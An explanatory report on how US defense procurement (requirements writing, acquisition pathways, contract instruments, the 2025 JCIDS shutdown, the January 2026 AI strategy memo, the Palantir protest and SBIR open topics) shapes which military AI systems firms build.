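# How defense procurement shapes which military AI gets built

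## How does a military buy AI, and where in the process can it influence what is built?

Defense procurement is how a defense ministry and its armed forces buy weapons, equipment and services. They now also buy artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from data to recognize objects in images, merge reports from many sensors, steer drones or suggest targets. Armed forces rarely write this software themselves. They describe a need, pay some firms to try to meet it, test the results and buy some of them in quantity. How they buy therefore has a large effect on which military AI systems get built.

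Most of the evidence comes from the United States. Its Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, asked Congress for about $1.8 billion specifically for AI in fiscal year 2025. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) reports that the department assembled a separate $13.4 billion portfolio for autonomy and AI for 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable because the later one includes drones and underwater vehicles, but a buyer of that size gets suppliers' attention.

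### One purchase in six steps

Procurement rules differ from country to country, but Goussac and Boulanin (2026) find a typical cycle of six phases in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The phases are need, specification, call for offers, selection, contract and delivery, and review. To see what happens in each, suppose an army wants software that recognizes vehicles in drone video. The army, the firms and all the figures in this example are made up.

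The need might come from a brigade whose drones send back more video than its analysts can watch. A column of trucks passes unnoticed, and staff officers report the problem. The army could train more analysts, or fly fewer drones over better-chosen places, instead of buying AI. It makes its biggest choice when it decides that the problem calls for recognition software. Goussac and Boulanin argue that states' legal obligations and policy commitments require procurement officials to ask whether and why they need an AI system. They also note that companies have heavily promoted AI as the solution to this excess of sensor data.

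Officials then write a specification, which turns the need into requirements that a tester can check. The software must find trucks, tanks and towed guns, and miss no more than one vehicle in ten. It must run on a rugged laptop with no network connection and show the analyst the video frame behind each alert. Each requirement favors some companies over others. The no-network requirement will probably deter a company that runs its models in its own data centers, and a requirement about snow or camouflage netting helps companies that already have footage of it.

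Next the army looks for possible suppliers of the software and publishes a call for offers. Who answers depends partly on the terms. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, describes why some firms outside the defense business find the Department of Defense an unattractive customer. They worry about intellectual property, face a long wait for an award, and need to set up an accounting system that only the government asks for.

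Suppose five firms reply. The army tests each of them on the same forty hours of unfamiliar video, compares the scores and negotiates with the best two. Much of the bargaining is about data, which may be harder to settle than price. The army's own footage, with labels added by its analysts, will improve the software. The two sides therefore have to agree on whether the firm may keep that footage and use it in products for other customers, and whether the army will get the labelled set back in a form that lets another company retrain the model five years later.

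US guidance gives program staff only partial help with such questions. Lugo and Davis imagined a more ambitious system that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a human operator. They traced this system and an ordinary flight-planning application through the planning documents that US rules require of a software program, and graded the guidance at each point as explicit, partial or absent. They graded the guidance on data as partial because the rules cover protecting data and negotiating rights to it, but set no program-level standard for where training data comes from, how good the labels are, or what a supplier must hand over for later retraining.

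AI differs most from older equipment at the contract and delivery stages. The winning firm may deliver a first version that soldiers like, but the software can start to miss vehicles when the brigade moves from dry plains to forest, because it learned from footage of plains. Somebody has to notice this problem, which engineers call drift, then retrain the model and test the new version before analysts rely on it. If the contract does not assign and price those jobs, the army must bargain for them later with a supplier that knows how hard it would be to replace. Lugo and Davis found the core software guidance weak or silent on drift and on what should trigger retraining. They studied the rules but did not observe program offices, so they cannot tell how often experienced staff fill the gaps on their own.

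In the review, the army compares what it got with what it needed and decides whether to renew, expand or drop the software. It then uses the result to help write the next specification.

For a fighter jet, these steps happen in sequence and can take well over a decade. The F-35 began as a concept in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. With AI, the steps overlap and repeat because developers keep changing the model as new data arrive, as Goussac and Boulanin point out. Britain made this overlap policy in 2024 with its Integrated Procurement Model, under which teams field a minimum version early and improve it in use. Equipment programs can take at most five years and digital programs three. Ukraine has moved further from the standard cycle. Its state-led Brave1 initiative runs an online marketplace where military units themselves choose from more than 1,000 products and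 buy directly.

### Requirement, pathway and contract

The requirement, the acquisition pathway and the contract instrument are easy to confuse. The requirement is the official statement of what the system must do, such as find vehicles while offline and miss at most one in ten. The acquisition pathway is the set of reviews, deadlines and documents the program has to get through. The contract instrument is the legal agreement with the firm, including payment, ownership and how the two sides settle disputes. Officials can usually change one without changing the others.

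A Space Force program that GAO examined shows how a program can change its acquisition pathway, and possibly its contract type, while the need stays the same. The service wanted command-and-control software for missile-warning satellites. In September 2023 it signed flexible prototype agreements with four teams of companies, and it is prototyping the software on a pathway with a five-year limit. It plans to award production in 2028, under either another flexible agreement or a standard contract, and to move the program onto a pathway designed for software.

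US programs can choose among six acquisition pathways, which managers may tailor and combine, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Adaptive Acquisition Framework Pathways*. Two of them matter most for AI. The middle tier of acquisition is for prototyping or fielding a system within five years, with fewer reviews than a major weapons program faces. It suits technology that is nearly ready, but the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some programs had entered it with technology that needed more time. The software acquisition pathway replaces a long, fixed list of requirements with a short planning phase and then repeated releases, starting with the simplest version that users can work with, called a minimum viable product.

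The standard rulebook for federal contracts is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which supplies default clauses, audits and dispute procedures. The government is rewriting all of it, and agencies already apply much of the streamlined text through temporary deviations, according to the White House budget office (OMB, 2026). The law firm Wiley's running account, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), lists proposed rules from June and September 2026, with a last set still to come.

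An other transaction agreement (OTA) is not governed by the FAR, and the two sides negotiate its terms largely from scratch. The department committed more than $18 billion through OTAs in fiscal 2024. If a firm won a prototype OTA in competition and the prototype succeeded, officials can give the firm a larger award, known in law as follow-on production, without competing the work again. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made OTAs the default for the software pathway, which is one reason people now treat the pathway and the contract as the same thing.

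The Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program reserves a share of agencies' research budgets for small firms and pays it out in phases, starting with a feasibility study. Host (2026), in *What SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Means for AFRL Contracts*, reports that the Air Force's research laboratory has resumed making awards since the program's renewal in March 2026. A program of record has its own line in the defense budget, and so has a prospect of lasting funding.

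Different offices have usually controlled requirements, contracting, testing and budget planning, which makes it hard for anyone to trade one off against another. The Army has changed that. *The Army's 2025 Acquisition Reforms Revolutionize Processes To Expedite Cutting-Edge Capabilities* (U.S. Army) describes six new organizations, each with a single leader over all four functions for its area.

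### Why a large buyer steers research it does not pay for

Firms and their investors spend money on research in the hope of later sales, so a dominant buyer can influence far more research than its own grants fund. In the vehicle software example, a firm would need to spend $3 million of its own money on development and expects $12 million in profit if the army picks its product. The investment makes sense only if the firm puts its chance of winning above one in four. Without any information from the army, it might estimate one in ten and decide not to build the software. Then the army publishes its specification and shows that it has a budget for the software. The firm raises its estimate to 40 percent, which makes the expected profit $4.8 million, and starts work before the army has paid it anything.

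The specification also determines which version the firm builds. If the army requires software that works offline, a cloud version has almost no chance of a sale, so the firm's engineers spend the year shrinking a model until it fits on a laptop. If three competitors do the same, the four firms might together spend $12 million on a problem the army chose, and only one gets the contract.

Policy experts assume that firms respond when a military states what it wants. Goussac and Boulanin urge states to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates and test protocols, so that firms can design for those expectations from the start and avoid costly changes later. The *Final Report* (2024) of the Commission on PPBE Reform, which Congress set up to review defense budgeting, calls for a new process that would signal technology priorities to industry. Neither report measures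 how strongly firms respond.

By this arithmetic, the response depends on the buyer having few rivals and on firms believing that the sale will come. Software for picking out towed guns has hardly any civilian customers, so the army has almost all the influence over what gets built. Software for counting trucks also sells to ports and road authorities, so the army is one customer among several. The other condition, firms' belief in the sale, is more fragile.

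### Between a prototype and a budget line

Suppose the vehicle software does well in trials in March 2027. Research money paid for the prototype but will not cover copies for forty brigades. For that the army needs a budget line, and armed forces plan budgets far ahead. The US fiscal year begins in October, so officials who propose a new line in spring 2027 can get the money in October 2028 at the earliest. The Defense Department's prototyping handbook, which George Mason University quotes in course material, puts the lag between identifying a funding need and having the funds at "nearly two years". In *Streamlining Defense Procurement to Bridge the Valley of Death*, Seraphin, who sat on the budget commission, gives the same figure for most new ideas.

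Congress can lengthen the wait, which people in the field call the valley of death, by passing a budget late. The government then runs on stopgap laws, which the commission notes generally forbid new starts. A firm with twenty employees and costs of $400,000 a month would need over $7 million to get from March 2027 to October 2028. It can ask its investors for money, find another customer or give up. A large contractor can wait, so which suppliers get through depends on their finances as well as the quality of their software.

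It is hard to establish how many products fail between prototype and production. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, made 450 prototype awards between fiscal 2016 and 2023 and reported that 51 percent of completed prototypes moved to production, according to GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025). The figure is the unit's own count and leaves out unfinished prototypes, and "production" can mean a small batch. The unit judged that its work up to 2023 had a limited effect, partly because the Defense Department has trouble scaling up new technology.

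The records are worse for the department as a whole. Officials reported 48 standard production contracts that had grown out of prototype OTAs, but GAO's auditors found that only seven fit that description.

Follow-on production lets officials skip a second competition but gives them no money to spend, so it does not close the gap. To help with funding, Congress created a separate fund of about $589 million in fiscal 2024 for the Defense Innovation Unit to get products into use.

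### Four points of influence, and a limit

An armed force can influence what firms build at four main points, which are when it writes the specification, funds early work, decides whether to accept a tested product, and buys in quantity. In the example, the specification pushes firms toward offline software. Early funding lets two of the five candidates continue, and the other three may drop the idea. At acceptance, testers can refuse a version that fails in forest. The purchase for forty brigades shows every firm in the market what to build next.

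These choices weaken or strengthen one another. If the specification mentions snow but nobody tests in snow, firms will learn to ignore that requirement. If the army buys in quantity regardless of the test results, firms will ignore the tests too. Money at the end of the process makes the earlier demands credible, so the gap before a budget line affects more people than the firms that fail there.

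All four depend on a supplier that wants the army's business enough to change its product. Much of today's AI comes from companies that have less reason to do so. The budget commission observes that defense laboratories and contractors led technology during the Cold War, and that commercial firms lead it now. In 2025 the department signed OTAs worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose general-purpose models serve businesses and the public first. A defense ministry can ask such a company for changes, but it has little say over what the company trains its next model to do.

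Contract rules can further narrow the military's influence. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that when an agency buys AI as a commercial product under Part 12 of the FAR, it starts from the seller's standard terms, including the acceptable use policy, and can get broader rights only if the seller agrees. Part 15 gives officials the most room under the FAR to negotiate their own terms, but it is slower, and agencies often avoid it for AI. Under an OTA, both the company and the government can negotiate every term.

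The limit applies most strongly to general models that the department licenses for department-wide office and staff work. It applies less to AI for drones, vehicles and forward posts with poor connections, where Lugo and Davis point out that the program office remains responsible for integration, testing and upgrades. The vehicle software falls in between. Its maker would probably start from an image model that another company trained for other purposes, then adapt it with the army's footage. The army can set the terms for that adaptation, but it has almost no control over the original training data and may never find out what was in it.

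## Who writes the requirements, and how does their wording steer developers?

In the US armed forces, officers on short assignments write most requirements, often on top of another job. Mansouri, McGrath and colleagues (2022) interviewed military staff, academics and executives for their *Report on Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS)*. Interviewees complained that writers move on soon after they learn the job, and that a simple formatting error can send a document back. Contracting and budgeting had their own certified professionals, but requirements did not. Someone who has never bought software may therefore set a numerical requirement that decides which companies stay in a competition.

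### What the document contains

GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* (2021) describes the two requirement documents that a large US program normally needed until 2025. In the Initial Capabilities Document, writers identified the gap between what the forces could do and what they needed to do, explained how it hurt operations and listed possible ways to close it. A Capability Development Document then proposed one system, with testable performance measures, the quantities needed and the dates. Writers commonly gave a measure two values, a threshold (the least the military would accept) and an objective (what it would like). They also listed interfaces, the other systems with which the new one had to exchange data.

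A threshold excludes every product that scores below it. Suppose four companies offer the vehicle-recognition software from the earlier example, and their products find 93, 91, 89 and 84 percent of vehicles. A threshold of 90 percent leaves two of them in the competition, 85 percent leaves three, and 95 percent leaves none. The company at 93 percent gains nothing from exceeding a 90 percent threshold unless the army gives credit for the extra points, so it will probably spend its next month of engineering on something else. Interface requirements also exclude products. If the army wants alerts to appear on the digital map its brigades already use, a company whose alerts appear only in its own viewer has to rebuild that part or drop out, however well its software finds vehicles.

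### The same need in three wordings

The army in this example tests on forty hours of drone video, which is 144,000 frames at one frame per second. Suppose 500 of them show a vehicle. The software scores each frame on how likely it is to contain a vehicle and raises an alert when the score passes a cutoff that the developer chooses.

Suppose the army requires only that the software detect at least 90 percent of vehicles. A developer can pass most easily by lowering the cutoff for raising an alert. A mediocre model might then find 480 of the 500 vehicles, or 96 percent, while also raising alerts on 2 percent of the empty frames. That would produce about 2,900 false alarms, more than one a minute, and only one alert in seven would be real. The model would still pass, as would a program that raised an alert on every frame, even though analysts would soon stop checking the alerts.

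Now the army adds a limit of two false alarms per hour, or 80 over the whole test. The developer can no longer pass by moving the cutoff, because a cutoff high enough to meet the limit might leave the mediocre model finding only 350 vehicles. The model has to get better at telling vehicles from lookalikes, so the developer spends money on footage of tractors, sheds and shadows. A model that barely passes finds 450 vehicles and raises 80 false alarms, so 85 percent of its alerts are real.

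That share holds only for video with as many vehicles as the test video had. On a quiet road with ten vehicles in forty hours, the same software finds nine and still raises 80 false alarms, so about one alert in ten is real. The software meets the requirement in both places, but analysts on the quiet road have little reason to trust its alerts. A careful writer would also limit the share of false alerts or require tests on quiet video.

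A third officer thinks the real aim is to hit the trucks before they move, and asks for no more than five minutes between the drone's first view of a vehicle and a strike on it. Suppose the whole chain now takes eight minutes and twenty seconds:

| Step | Seconds |
| --- | --- |
| Sending the video | 15 |
| Recognition software | 5 |
| Analyst's check | 60 |
| Commander's approval | 240 |
| Weapon assignment and flight | 180 |

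The developer has to save 200 seconds, and a perfect recognition model would save only five seconds. If the weapon's time is fixed, nearly all of the saving has to come from the five minutes that people spend checking and approving. The developer will therefore build ranked target lists, approval screens with the details already filled in, and perhaps a way to bypass the analyst. The requirement doesn't limit errors, so software that quickly passes a false alarm to a weapon can still meet it. The requirement also gives a large advantage to a company whose software already connects to command networks and weapons, while a small company that is good at image recognition has little to offer.

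All three officers started with the same column of trucks, and each could defend their wording as a plain statement of what the army wants.

### Two decades of joint requirements

For 22 years the main US check on such choices was the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS. The Department of Defense set it up in 2003 to review requirements from the viewpoint of all the armed services. Mansouri and colleagues illustrate the need with the second battle of Fallujah in 2004, where soldiers relied on radios and marines mainly on internet chat, so the two forces struggled to communicate. A service wrote the requirements documents, staff across the department commented on them, and the Joint Requirements Oversight Council gave final approval. The council consists of the services' second-ranking officers under the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

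JCIDS was a weak filter, approving virtually every proposal it received in its early years. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*, Mark Gunzinger, a retired Air Force colonel and former Pentagon official, explained that the council's members told one another, "We'll support your requirements if you support our requirements."

Critics of JCIDS complained most about its slowness, and the figure they cited most was 800 days. Dan Patt and William Greenwalt used it in a February 2025 report for the Hudson Institute, a think tank. In August, Greenwalt (2025) wrote in *JCIDS is dead. Thank God. Here’s what comes next* that the system once took 800 days "to bless a single requirement document".

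The figure almost certainly comes from the 852 days in the study by Mansouri and colleagues, which measured something else. Congress had asked for an assessment of the process, and the Joint Staff gave the researchers dates for 20 Navy documents submitted between 2016 and 2021. The documents were classified, so the researchers could not tell a simple requirement from a complex one. The data also did not show how long any one program needed to get both its Initial Capabilities Document and its Capability Development Document approved. The researchers therefore built a computer model of the steps, gave each step a range of durations taken from the data, or the Navy's target time where data were missing, and ran it 1,000 times. The model averaged 516 days for the first document and 336 for the second, which the researchers added to get 852.

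The 852 days is a simulated total for two documents in one service. It leaves out the study of alternatives that comes between them, which would lengthen the real wait. It includes the Navy's own drafting and reviews, so the joint system caused only part of the delay. A Navy official who managed the process did confirm that the model and its results looked right.

Other evidence confirms that the process was slow, but not how slow. GAO followed 12 documents from three military departments, and none completed the process in the 103 days that the Joint Staff's guidance suggested. Joint Staff officials admitted that they had never measured how long documents took, and GAO found their database unreliable. US Special Operations Command did similar work much faster, approving five full development documents in an average of 157 days and 15 shorter ones in 85, according to the Acquisition Innovation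 Research Center (2024), the university group behind the Navy study.

The delay mattered less for AI than one would expect from the headline number, because programs could already avoid much of it. Since 2018 the joint council had concentrated on requirements that affected several services and left the rest to the individual services. The Joint Staff had an expedited route for software, and the five-year middle tier of acquisition bypassed JCIDS.

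### Ranked problems with money attached

On August 20, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Joint Staff to close JCIDS. The Department of War reissued the order in November as *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Each service now decides its own requirements. The Joint Staff handles a document only if the Vice Chairman signs a memo giving the legal reason it must, and then it has 15 days and one round of comments. It returns all other documents without action.

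Each year the council ranks the Key Operational Problems facing the joint force, which describe things commanders cannot do. A new Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board, led by the deputy secretary and the Vice Chairman, picks from the top of that list and recommends money for solutions. The money comes from a Joint Acceleration Reserve, a part of the budget that the department's cost analysts hold back each cycle. A new engineering office is supposed to describe each problem to companies, run experiments with their products and tell the board what worked.

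Developers can now start from a military problem instead of a specification. Suppose the council ranks "find mobile missile launchers before they relocate" near the top. Under the old system, a company would have waited for a service to turn that problem into a specification for a particular system. Now it can bring a drone, a satellite service or software to an experiment and argue that its approach works. Software for one army's overloaded analysts would stay outside this process and be left to that army.

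Under the order, officials allocate the reserve during the yearly budget review, and the money then goes to a service through the department's budget request, which Congress still has to approve. The first such cycle is for fiscal 2027, which began only in October 2026. Greenwalt reads the order as a promise that whoever solves a joint problem gets the money in the same budget cycle, but the order promises less than that. The reserve could spare a company from having to persuade a service to find room in its budget for the product, but the company would still have to wait for a budget.

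Gunzinger, who considers the new system clearly better, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it has a gap at the top. The Pentagon's policy office writes the defense strategy but has no named place on the board, whose staff work falls to budget analysts and the Joint Staff. Adding a policy official would be easy. Ensuring compatibility between services, the original reason for JCIDS, is harder. The engineering office is responsible for compatibility on the ranked problems, but a service that buys AI for its own use now faces fewer outside questions about whether the other services can read its output.

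The department formally put the framework into effect in January 2026, according to a report published on the 30th (Bertuca, 2026, *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process*). In February, the Air Force announced that it was gathering its strategy, force design and requirements work into one headquarters office (U.S. Air Force, *USAF implements restructure of Strategy, Design, Requirements directorate*).

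There is little public evidence of the reform's results. The average time to deliver a weapon system rose again in 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026), which reports on GAO's annual review. That is almost no evidence either way about the reform, because the programs in the review mostly got their requirements under the old rules. A fairer test would be whether the first products from the experiments get production money, but it is too early to tell.

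### Reading the January 2026 AI strategy as a requirement

Hegseth has also told suppliers directly what he wants from AI. The strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, a six-page memo to senior leaders and commanders, describes the capabilities the department wants, with dates and measures of success. It is not legally a requirement document, but companies can read it as one.

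Its center is a list of seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

- Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI.
- Agent Network develops AI agents, software that carries out tasks in several steps, for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.
- Ender's Foundry speeds up AI-based simulation.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
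- Project Grant is meant to replace fixed deterrence with "dynamic pressure". The memo does not explain this further.
- GenAI.mil gives commercial AI models to the department's three million staff.
- Enterprise Agents develops agents for office work.

The department's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs the effort, still listed the same seven in September 2026.

Each project had six months, until early July, to show something to its intended users, and its leader reports progress every month. Every service and command had 30 days to name at least three more projects on the same model. Some of the money comes from the Joint Acceleration Reserve, so a fund designed around ranked military problems also supports projects that Hegseth chose.

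The memo sets four main criteria for AI suppliers. The department wants to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and the memo makes this "a primary procurement criterion". Models must do well on benchmarks of objectivity. Contracts must allow any lawful use. Program managers must insist on modular designs that let another company replace a component without the main contractor's help. Hegseth gave the AI office 30 days to define measures of deployment speed for the seven projects, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Continued funding for tools will depend mainly on data about their use and effect on missions.

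These criteria resemble the sensor-to-strike wording in the vehicle example. They cover speed, freshness and adoption, but the memo sets no error rate for any of the seven projects. Hegseth openly accepts that trade-off, writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A company that follows these criteria will release often and make its product easy to install. It will also want many users, because logins are much easier to count than effects on a mission. These incentives favor general chatbots and office agents over a tool that forty sonar specialists use or a warning system that is valuable because it rarely goes off. The 30-day rule also favors general models, since it depends on a public release date, which a company training a small model on military footage may never have.

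Project offices can still write accuracy limits into their own specifications. Hegseth also wants operators to give feedback within days, which could expose a bad tool quickly. The modular design rule helps small suppliers by giving them a way into systems that a large contractor built.

The department itself probably cannot meet the 30-day rule. Courtney (2026) reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, that all three military departments routinely take three to six months or longer to authorize software for their networks. In the Army, a tool cleared for office networks needs a separate assessment before it goes to the field. Hegseth created a board that can waive some reviews, but Courtney objects that it deals with obstacles one at a time, after they appear, and proposes a standing certification system that all the services would accept. Until such a system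 exists, the rule will probably favor companies that already have authorized products on military networks, which is nearly the opposite of the open competition Hegseth calls for elsewhere in the memo.

### Palantir against the Army

The memo favors commercial products, but ten years earlier the Army wanted an intelligence system developed for it. In December 2015 it invited bids for one contractor to design, develop and integrate the second version of its Distributed Common Ground System, software that brings intelligence reports, maps and sensor data together for analysts. Palantir, a data-analysis company, already sold a platform that it said could do most of the job, and some Army units in Afghanistan had asked for it. But because the Army was buying a development project, Palantir could not offer a finished product.

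The Army excluded Palantir by describing its need as work for engineers to do, so it never compared the company's platform with a performance threshold such as a detection rate or a processing speed.

Palantir protested to GAO, which also hears disputes over federal contracts, and lost in May 2016. It then sued in the Court of Federal Claims. Its case rested on a 1994 law, the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, which requires agencies to state their requirements, as far as practicable, so that commercial products can compete. Agencies must also research the market before inviting bids. The Army had sent questions to companies beforehand, but asked mainly about their capacity to run a development project. It then concluded, with little explanation, that no commercial product would meet its needs.

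In October 2016 Judge Marian Blank Horn ruled that the Army had broken the law and barred it from awarding the contract until it had properly considered commercial products. The federal appeals court upheld her decision in September 2018. Neither court told the Army to buy from Palantir or found that its software met the need. The Army had already changed course in March 2018, when it chose Palantir and Raytheon, a large defense contractor, to compete for orders worth up to $876 million. It had soldiers try both products and a year later picked Palantir's for the first order.

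The case shows that a requirement's wording can decide the outcome before testing begins, and that a company with money for lawyers can sometimes force a rewrite.

### Loose problems or testable numbers

Palantir's experience supports the argument that requirements should start from a problem. Officials who specify a solution can only get solutions they have already thought of, and in AI their ideas are likely to be out of date. Mansouri and colleagues reached a similar view from interviews and reading on other military buyers. High-level requirements left room for different designs, while very specific ones narrowed the eventual system too early and caused arguments among reviewers. Greenwalt adds that companies without large lobbying budgets benefit when they can show a working product.

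The case for precise requirements is stronger for AI than for most equipment, because developers train and tune software toward whatever the buyer measures. The army that asked only for detection got thousands of false alarms and would have had no grounds to complain. A numerical requirement also protects the buyer when a supplier or an enthusiastic general wants to go ahead despite poor results. And a company that loses a competition can check a measured result, but not an officer's impression after a demonstration.

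The Army's expensive program to develop augmented-reality headsets for close combat fits neither side neatly, though it is sometimes cited as proof for this one. The Army spent eight years and three acquisition efforts on the headsets. It received nearly 10,000 of the first two versions, which do not meet soldiers' needs and are going into storage, GAO reported in 2026. A tighter specification might have stopped some of those purchases, but GAO attributes such waste to programs that take too long to fail. A precise requirement does not help if the buyer orders thousands before soldiers have accepted the product.

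The two camps are partly arguing about different parts of the same requirements document. Under the 1994 law that Palantir relied on, officials can specify exactly what function and performance they need, but they should leave room for existing products. The Army went wrong by specifying how it would get the software. In the vehicle example, the officers who left out false alarms were too vague about what the software had to do. A good requirement for military AI would leave the design open but be strict about errors, including the conditions under which testers will count them.

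The new US system could produce requirements like that, since the engineering office is supposed to refine each ranked problem into more specific needs as experiments go on. Much depends on who sets the scoring for an experiment, and when. If officials publish the error limits before companies arrive, developers can work toward them. If officials wait to see the products, they are likely to adopt the first impressive demonstration as the standard, which would let the company that gave it shape much of the requirement.

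## Do small-business awards change what firms develop?

The argument over loose and precise requirements rests mostly on cases like Palantir's, but economists have measured the difference in one program. In 2018 the US Air Force began offering small firms research money for any technology they thought the service might need, while still holding competitions for products its own staff had specified. Both kinds of award came from the SBIR program, one of the few ways for a new firm to get into defense work. Howell, Rathje and colleagues followed winners and losers for at least three years in *Opening up Military Innovation* (2024), which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2025. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and the team used applications and scores that the service does not publish.

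### Three phases and a right to skip competition

Federal agencies that spend at least $100 million a year on research by outside organizations must reserve 3.2 percent of that money for SBIR, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). The largest agencies also reserve 0.45 percent for a sister program, Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), which funds firms working with a university or other research institution. American-owned companies with 500 or fewer employees can apply. The Department of Defense is the biggest funder, awarding nearly $3 billion under the two programs in fiscal 2023. That is about half the federal total, according to *SBIR and STTR Reauthorization and the Future of Small Business Innovation* (2026), from the think tank CSIS.

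The Air Force has typically paid $150,000 over nine months for a Phase I feasibility study. Phase II pays $300,000 to $2 million over one or two years for a prototype. In Phase III the firm tries to sell the product, and SBIR pays nothing. A military office that wants the product must pay for it from its own budget, but it may sign a contract with the firm without another competition.

This right can be worth more than the award. Suppose the firm with the vehicle-recognition software wins $150,000 in Phase I and spends nearly all of it on wages, leaving perhaps $10,000 in profit. There is a one-in-five chance that the army will later want the software for its forty brigades, and that order would bring the firm $2 million in profit. If the army had to hold a new competition and the firm had a one-in-four chance of winning it, the firm's expected profit from the order would be $100,000. If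 the army could buy directly, it would be $400,000. The right gives the firm a good reason to put its own money into the software, at no extra cost to the army.

Sharon Belenzon and Larisa Cioaca (2021) found that government research contracts draw in private research spending because firms expect that the contracts may lead to sales without competition. Che, Iossa and Rey (2021) reached a similar view in theory. They argue that when the buyer lacks full information, the right to a contract is a better reward for innovation than a cash prize. They also argue that when a firm brings an idea nobody asked for, the buyer does best to give that firm the follow-on contract.

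However, the right does not oblige the army to buy. Congress also seems to think that officials use it too little. In the *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act*, which renewed the program in 2026, Congress ordered training for contracting officers on Phase III contracts without competition and told agencies to write model contracts for them.

### Two kinds of competition

In a conventional topic, the Air Force names the technology it wants. In one, it sought an electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. Most conventional topics came from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

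Open topics started in May 2018, one in each of the year's three rounds, and gave firms no direction about technology. A Phase I winner got only $50,000 and three months, and had to deliver a short report. The winner's main job was to find someone in the Air Force who might want to buy what it was making.

Otherwise the two competitions worked the same way. Three government evaluators independently scored each application on its technology, its team and its commercial prospects. Sometimes the same people scored applications to both competitions. A lower price did not help an applicant. Officials funded proposals from the top of the ranking down until the money ran out.

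### Near-winners and near-losers

Good firms are more likely to win awards and also more likely to win contracts without them, so a comparison of all winners with all losers would be misleading. Howell and colleagues therefore compared firms whose proposals ranked just above the funding cutoff with firms whose proposals ranked just below it. When there is enough money for 100 proposals, for example, numbers 100 and 101 are almost equally good, but only one gets an award. If firms just above the cutoff do better in later years than firms just below it, across many competitions, the award is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The study also included firms further from the cutoff but gave them less weight.

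The method fails if evaluators can get a favored firm above the award cutoff, but the team found no sign of this. Firms did not bunch just above the cutoff, and those on either side were similar before the decision. The evaluators also disagreed a good deal, so a single evaluator could rarely have decided the outcome.

The main sample has 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Of these, 1,227 applied to conventional topics and 1,056 to open ones. The team tracked them until January 2023.

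| Outcome after the decision | Share of all applicants | Effect of winning a conventional award | Effect of winning an open award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense contract outside SBIR, over $50,000 | 16.6% | −8.6 points (may be chance) | +11.4 points |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 (may be chance) | +11.8 |
| Patent | 11.2% | −8.7 (borderline) | +8.9 |
| Patent of above-median originality | 3.6% | −1.4 (may be chance) | +7.0 |
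| More than one further SBIR award | 3.1% | +9.3 (borderline) | −0.7 |

The direction of the effects of open-topic awards is more certain than their size. The statistics Howell and colleagues report imply that the effect on defense contracts could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2 to 21 percentage points.

The sample that showed no benefit from conventional awards is small enough to hide a gain of up to about 7 percentage points in a firm's chance of a defense contract. A larger sample of 21,365 proposals going back to 2003 makes a gain that large unlikely. In that sample, winning a conventional award changed a firm's chance of a defense contract by −2.0 points, give or take 2.5. There was also no benefit in 2003 to 2016, when there were no open topics to attract the best ideas.

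Winning a conventional award raised a firm's chance of winning further SBIR awards by 9.3 percentage points in the main sample. That is large relative to the average of 3.1 percent, but the average is low because every applicant in that sample was new to the program. In the larger sample, where 46 percent of applicants won more than one further award, a conventional award added 3.2 points. Even the smaller gain is the wrong result for a program that Congress meant as a way into larger contracts. Open awards have not had this effect so far, but they are new, and firms may still come to depend on them.

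Howell and colleagues think a $50,000 award can change what a firm does because the winner can show investors evidence that a very large customer is interested. The winner also has a fair chance of a Phase II award, which averages about $830,000. The size of the first award seems to matter little, since the effects did not measurably change when the Air Force raised it to $75,000 in one round. Anduril, now a large maker of autonomous weapons, got its first government contract through an open award in 2019.

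### Was it openness, or the firms that applied?

Open topics attracted different companies. Almost 10 percent of applicants already had venture capital, compared with 2 percent for conventional topics, and more of them were in the San Francisco, Boston or New York areas. Open topics may therefore have worked only by attracting better firms, in which case the Air Force could have kept its specifications and advertised in Silicon Valley. The team tested this explanation in three ways.

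They adjusted the results for each firm's age and size, and for 25 types of technology identified from the wording of the proposals, but the estimates barely changed. They also split the firms at the median age of four years. Open awards raised venture funding mainly among the young firms, as the start-up explanation predicts, but the gain in defense contracts was clearer among the older ones. Under deliberately harsh assumptions, unrecorded differences between firms, such as ambition, could explain about half of open topics' advantage in contracts and venture funding.

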